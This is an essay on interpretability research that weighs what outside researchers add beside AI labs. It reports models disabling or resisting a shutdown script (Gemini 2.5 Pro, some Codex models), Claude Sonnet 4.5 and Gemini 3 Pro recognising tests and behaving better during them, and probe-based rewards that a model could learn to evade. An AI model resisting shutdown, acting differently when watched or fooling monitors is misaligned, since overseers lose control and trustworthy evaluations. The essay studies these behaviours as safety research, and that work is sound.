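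Developmental interpretability, the work of Timaeus and Daniel Murfet's group in Melbourne, is a better candidate. It tracks a model's training with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of weights with a low loss shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. If a model has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the weights with a loss below 0.01 span a width of 0.2, and those below 0.0001 span 0.02. If the loss is *w*⁴, the widths are 0.63 and 0.2. The second model's range is wider and shrinks more slowly, so its coefficient is lower (1/4 instead of 1/2), and it is simpler under the theory.

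In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked this coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and used it to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned longer phrases, and later formed attention heads that look at the previous token and heads that continue a repeated pattern. Anthropic had studied how the pattern-repeating heads form in 2022, but no lab team is known to have built a programme around the learning coefficient. The coefficient's practical value is uncertain, because the clearest results come from models far smaller than the ones people use.

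Causal abstraction also passes, mainly because Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard turned a common experiment into a formal test. A researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital", and then looks for the part of the model that stores the state. She swaps that part between the Dallas and Oakland prompts and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps for which it does. In 2023 the Stanford group applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of saying whether a price lay between two limits. The best match was an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

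In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues let the search for the variables use any nonlinear transformation of the activations, and language models with random weights scored 100% on a task they couldn't do. A high score therefore means little unless researchers restrict the search. The lab teams use swaps constantly, as in the J-lens experiments, but the formal theory has remained mostly academic work. Geiger has since published with Goodfire.

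Goodfire also applies interpretability to scientific models to learn about the science itself. It worked with the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, to train an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. One feature activated on prophages, the viral DNA that sits inside bacterial genomes, and on short stretches of DNA in the bacteria's immune system that are copied from viruses. This suggests that the model had learned something about where the DNA came from, though biologists already knew of the link. Goodfire announced partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine in 2025, but the announcements alone are not evidence of findings. The lab teams concentrate on language models, so this work probably counts as an outside addition, although Tom McGrath and Been Kim had studied, while both were at Google's labs, what the chess program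 AlphaZero learned.

Other research at Goodfire overlaps more with the labs' work. Several of its 2026 papers study the curved shapes that concepts form in activations, which Anthropic had also studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire has also trained models using signals from their own activations, and Anthropic and Alibaba have likewise used activation directions during training. In *Features as Rewards*, from February 2026, Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect when a model is probably making a claim up. They then used the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that Gemma 3 12B learned to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. With the probes still running as it answered, the trained model was 58% less likely than the original to state something false, and its results on standard benchmarks held up.

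The objection to this kind of training is that it may make the probes unreliable. A model rewarded when a probe doesn't fire can learn to be truthful, or it can learn to make false claims in a form the probe doesn't detect. An auditor who later relied on similar probes might then miss those claims. Running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model prevents the trained model from evading them by changing its own activations. It could still learn to word false claims so that the frozen copy represents them as true. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the trained model's claims against a source that played no part in the reward, and repeat the check as training went on.

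## Whether one more outside researcher still adds something

Most of the outside researchers described so far started when the field was tiny. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that anyone who joins a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced people, almost regardless of how good they are. He joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an ordinary researcher and took over the team when its leader stepped down a few months later. Someone who starts in late 2026 joins hundreds of others and can't count on gaining seniority that quickly.

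The crowding argument is a reason for that person to do something else:

1. The labs have more staff, more computing power and access to frontier models.
2. Outside researchers mostly do work that the labs would otherwise do.
3. The labs publish what they find, so everybody gets the result anyway.
4. One more outside researcher therefore adds little.

The conclusion could be true even if earlier outsiders added a great deal, because it is only about the next one.

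### Staff, computing power and access

The labs don't have more staff in total than the outside groups. McAleese's guesses add up to 82 people in nine outside groups, compared with 40 at Anthropic. A lab team can also be small. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team, says there were five people on Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

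The labs' greater computing power matters for training hundreds of SAEs, but much less for probes, steering vectors or the J-lens, which one engineer fitted to GPT-2 Medium in 40 minutes.

Access is the labs' clearest advantage, but each lab has it only for its own models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. From its written reasoning, they concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied. Palisade, an outside research group, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction. Nanda's team could only speculate about the reason, because Codex is closed to them too.

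### Substitutes for lab work, and for each other

Some outside work has duplicated what a lab was doing. The first SAE papers on language models came out three weeks apart, and the academic and Google DeepMind tests of SAE probes came out about a month apart. But the Google DeepMind team writes that it considers its access, training data and computing power when picking projects, and looks for those it can do better than people elsewhere. A lab that chooses this way leaves many projects that outsiders could do equally well. No lab is known to have a team working on parameter decomposition or the learning coefficient.

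Newcomers are probably more likely to duplicate one another's work than a lab's. *A Pragmatic Vision* warns that once a finding goes viral, many people will have the same idea for a follow-up. This happened with the J-lens in July 2026, when several people fitted it to small open models within days. Because of those replications, another one that month would have added little, regardless of the size of Anthropic's team.

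### What the labs publish

The labs have published a lot, including results that made their own work look worse. Google DeepMind published its negative SAE results in March 2025 and its reasons for changing direction that December. Dan Hendrycks, who had criticised the whole programme, thanked Nanda for the second post, saying that most people pivot quietly.

The labs publish their methods more reliably than the data and models behind them. Anthropic described Garcon but didn't release it, and Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't get the dataset behind Anthropic's classifier result. Nanda's team has used AI graders to search the records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour. The team found signs that the model sometimes recognised when it was being tested, and Google discussed the work briefly in a safety report. Outsiders can't search the records themselves for anything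 the team missed.

People outside a lab can't count the results it never mentions. When Transformer, a news publication about AI, ran an article on the insularity of AI safety research, one reader worried in the comments that the labs publish selectively to protect their reputations, but gave no example. The third premise is therefore partly true, and nobody can measure how far it holds. If a lab does keep a result private, outsiders who rediscover it add more than the crowding argument implies, because theirs is the only public version.

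### An estimate of the added value

The premises affect different parts of one calculation:

- added value = *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *m* − *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the labs would never do the work, *V* is its full value, *v* is the value of having it one month earlier, and *m* is the number of months gained if the labs would have done it eventually. *A* is what the researcher would have achieved elsewhere in the same time. For a single researcher, *p* should be the chance that nobody else would do the work, since other outsiders might do it too.

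The numbers below are invented, and value is in arbitrary units. The first project is a public version of a tool that the labs already have in private. It would be worth 2 units a month for 50 months, until something better replaced it, for a total of 100. This leaves out lab staff, who gain nothing from a tool they already use. The second project is to check a lab's published claim, which nobody inside the lab has a reason to do.

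| | Tool, 2022 | Same tool, 2026 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the labs never do it (*p*) | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Full value (*V*) | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Value per month (*v*) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Months gained otherwise (*m*) | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Achieved elsewhere (*A*) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Added value** | **44.6** | **1.4** | **8.2** |

For the tool in 2022, the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 2 × 12 − 25 = 44.6. By 2026 the labs are more likely to release something similar, and sooner, so the same work adds almost nothing. Other outsiders might also build the tool, which lowers the total further. If there is a 5% chance that nobody else would build it, and the work otherwise gains only one month, the total is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 × 1 − 25 = −18.1, and the researcher should do something else.

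The check is worth less than half as much as the tool but adds more in 2026, because it probably wouldn't happen otherwise. Its full value, *V*, depends on how doubtful the claim is. Suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being false, exposing a false claim would save other researchers 180 units of wasted work, and confirming a true one is worth 5. Then *V* is 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 5 = 40. If the claim is 98% likely to be true, *V* falls to 8.5, less than the 25 the researcher could have achieved elsewhere, even if nobody else would ever run the check.

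Some checks do get neglected, but not only at the labs. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writes that every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He says researchers therefore use weaker tests, because nobody wants to publish a result that meets a higher standard but looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao works at OpenAI and was giving his personal view. The incentive he describes affects a doctoral student who needs publications at least as much as it does lab staff.

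The value of *A* is easy to overstate when the alternative is a job at a lab. If a researcher would produce 60 units there and the next candidate would have produced 50, taking the job adds 10. The figure is higher for a researcher who is much better than the other applicants, or whom the lab would hire in addition to them.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*p* also depends on what the labs decide not to do, and the best-documented decision of this kind is Google DeepMind's. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

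The first was its experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 trying to lower their reconstruction error, without knowing how low it needed to be or what lowering it would make possible. Nanda said in his talk that he didn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more when it used SAEs for practical tasks. Like Peng and Movva's group, it concluded that SAEs are better for discovering unexpected concepts than for detecting known ones.

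Full reverse-engineering also looked no closer. Dictionaries still left large errors, and models often compensate when a researcher switches off one part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Most methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters, that of large models acting over many steps.

The newer models also gave researchers real problems to work on. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector.

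The 8% calls for some caution because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused some of what the tests measured. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers must check for it.

#### What the team asks others to do

The team invited researchers in industry and academia to adopt the same approach if they share its aim of a safe transition to AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A project should start from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The researcher then picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The approach allows open-ended exploration, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

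The advice to start simple suits outsiders, because prompting, probes and steering take little computing power. Nanda's team says it mostly left its own advantages out of the post, but the post also describes an approach that suits outsiders less. Lindsey's group explores without a fixed task and looks for an objective test at the end. Its project that led to the Assistant Axis ran for a month or two without a clear goal. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has good judgement and is among the first to examine each new Claude model and its training records. It doesn't expect most readers to be in that position, so it asks outsiders, who are less likely to stumble on something new, to be stricter about following their curiosity.

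### The case for curiosity

David Bau gave the opposite advice a week later at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when fine glass had a practical use in spectacles. In 1609 Galileo improved the Dutch spyglass and showed Venice's senators ships that were still hours away. Then, out of curiosity, he pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants researchers to use AI models, the first thinking systems that anyone can take apart, to ask what thinking is, even without a practical reason.

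A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been working on whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The change brings him closer to Nanda's team, which also wants exploration to start somewhere promising. They still differ over whether a project must pass a practical test within weeks.

Other critics worried about what the practical test would select for. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on *A Pragmatic Vision* that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have given one. One reply was that most progress comes from small, practical steps. A blogger, Yogesh, points out in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. The work that survives is then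 whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything.

Gao argues that understanding has practical value of its own. He compares current practice to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time instead of using a debugger that shows the program's whole state. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to tell whether it will work on a different kind of model. As evidence of progress, he notes that a well-known 2022 study needed over two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, while his team at OpenAI has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But his team trained new models that are easier to interpret, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

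Nanda's team grants much of this. It accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, says that its own members disagree about how much to do, and wants some of the field to continue with it. It claims only that the next researcher should be more practical, because most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. The evidence for that preference is thin. The team calls it a "sense" of the field and finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The *Shallow review* estimates for 2025 give the team some support, since they suggest that probably fewer full-time staff worked on pragmatic interpretability than on sparse dictionaries. But the review came out only about two weeks after the call to change direction, and the balance may have shifted since.

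The estimate shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. A project with a 2% chance of being worth 2,000 units has an expected full value of 40, the same as the invented check. But on average 49 out of 50 such projects fail, and after two weeks the one that will succeed may look like the others. If more people follow the Google DeepMind team's advice, fewer will attempt such projects, and *p* will rise for anyone who still does.

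### What remains open to outsiders

Bau thinks the most important research would help people keep understanding the world as AI systems take over more of the thinking, for instance by teaching people things that a model has learned and no human knew. He ranks this above detecting deception and the science of thinking, and says the field doesn't do enough of it. Much of this work needs experiments with human learners, which a university can run as well as a lab can.

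Outside researchers can also take on long projects with no early benefit, now that Google DeepMind's team has turned away from them. Gao names several that outsiders lead, including parameter decomposition and the theory behind the learning coefficient, as promising ways to reach full understanding.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team points to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Most interpretability methods explain how a model produces one token, but a chain of thought contains thousands, each drawn partly at random. The team called the area extremely neglected, and trainees it supervised have developed a method that needs only a model anyone can run. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the twelfth sentence of a chain of thought matters. She has the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after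 it. If 40 of the first set and 85 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raised the chance of success by 45 percentage points. She can then study that sentence with other tools. The area may be less neglected now than in December 2025, partly because of the post.

Comparisons between companies' models also suit outsiders, as the Codex case shows. An outsider can't be the first to examine a new frontier model's activations or search its training records, so projects that depend on either are a poor fit.

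### Dependence on the labs

This holds only if outsiders can keep working and are free to publish what they find. They rely on the labs for models, components, money and jobs, so one could object that they are an extension of the labs.

Outside researchers most commonly depend on companies for the models they study. In November 2026 Neuronpedia hosted 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Google had made 21 of them and Alibaba 12. If a company lost interest in releasing models, people would still have copies of the old ones, but outsiders would be explaining systems that fewer and fewer people use.

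Money also flows from the labs. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, supports Neuronpedia and pays its fellows, a large share of whom it later offers jobs. Hiring has reached many of the researchers in the earlier sections:

| Researcher | Earlier work | Lab post |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | TransformerLens, 2022 | Google DeepMind, leading the team by June 2024 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | SAEs for Pythia models, September 2023 | Anthropic, by 2025 |
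| Samuel Marks | Sparse feature circuits, March 2024 | Anthropic, by 2026 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Tests of SAE probes, February 2025 | Anthropic, by 2026 |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Parameter decomposition, January 2025 | Google DeepMind, after February 2026 |

These cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of outsiders leave. Researchers also move the other way, as when Tom McGrath left Google DeepMind and co-founded Goodfire.

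Dependence on the labs does the most damage when outside researchers check the labs' work. A free software library works equally well whoever paid for it, but readers have reason to discount a favourable verdict from someone who hopes for a job at the lab being checked. Kantamneni's case is somewhat reassuring, because his paper cast doubt on an Anthropic result and he later worked there. But nobody can observe the criticisms that people decided not to write. One commenter on the Transformer article advised researchers to have several sources of income, including paid work unrelated to their research. That protects their independence but leaves less time for research.

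People usually reply that researchers who join a lab take their ideas with them, so their outside work keeps adding value there. This is plausible for Cunningham, who went from SAEs to *Circuit Tracing*, and for Marks, who went on to natural language autoencoders. It's hard to say how much of the value came from hiring them, because labs also use ideas from people they haven't hired. Anthropic built on Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's transcoder method after reading about it. Nanda's team says several outsiders influenced its change of direction, including Stephen Casper of MIT and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research. Neither had joined Google DeepMind. Labs probably do need to hire researchers to gain their practical skill, such as knowing which experiments tend to fail, and the outside groups then lose that skill.

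### Cheap research by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents began doing some of the work that newcomers used to learn from. Lin and colleagues describe a program by Zach Goldfine, who was still taking the ARENA course, that has an agent replicate an interpretability paper. The user names a paper and a model in a short prompt, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results for review. Goldfine used it for the draft replication of Anthropic's emotion paper on six open models. Chanin had Claude work autonomously on improving SAEs, using SynthSAEBench to score each attempt.

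Suppose an agent cuts the invented check from five months to one, so that *A* falls from 25 to 5. Other people have agents too, so the chance that nobody else would run the check falls from 80% to 30%, and the months gained if someone else would run it fall from six to three. The added value is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 1 × 3 − 5 = 9.1, slightly more than before and in a fifth of the time. If the check is so obvious that there is only a 5% chance nobody else would run it, and doing it first gains one month, the total is 2 + 0.95 − 5, or about −2. Agents therefore make a researcher more productive on checks that few others would think of, and make the obvious ones hardly worth doing. The researcher could also use agents in another job, which raises *A* and makes both results a little worse.

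Agents may also give an advantage to whoever can afford the most computing power. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to explain other models. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second network answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. The approach improves with more data and computing power, and the labs have the most of both.

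Human judgement still seems scarce. In July 2025 Nanda thought language models were good at junior-level work and poor at expert work, though they have improved a lot since. Agents' replications need checking, and Neuronpedia's team wants to compare them with ones people did by hand. The team also thinks agents are least likely to try ideas from distant fields. Its example is Michael Kenney, a physical scientist who used a method from systems biology to look for small wiring patterns that recur across attribution graphs. A newcomer with that kind of background may add more than one who has read the same papers as everyone else, although Lin and colleagues expect the human advantage to last only "for now".
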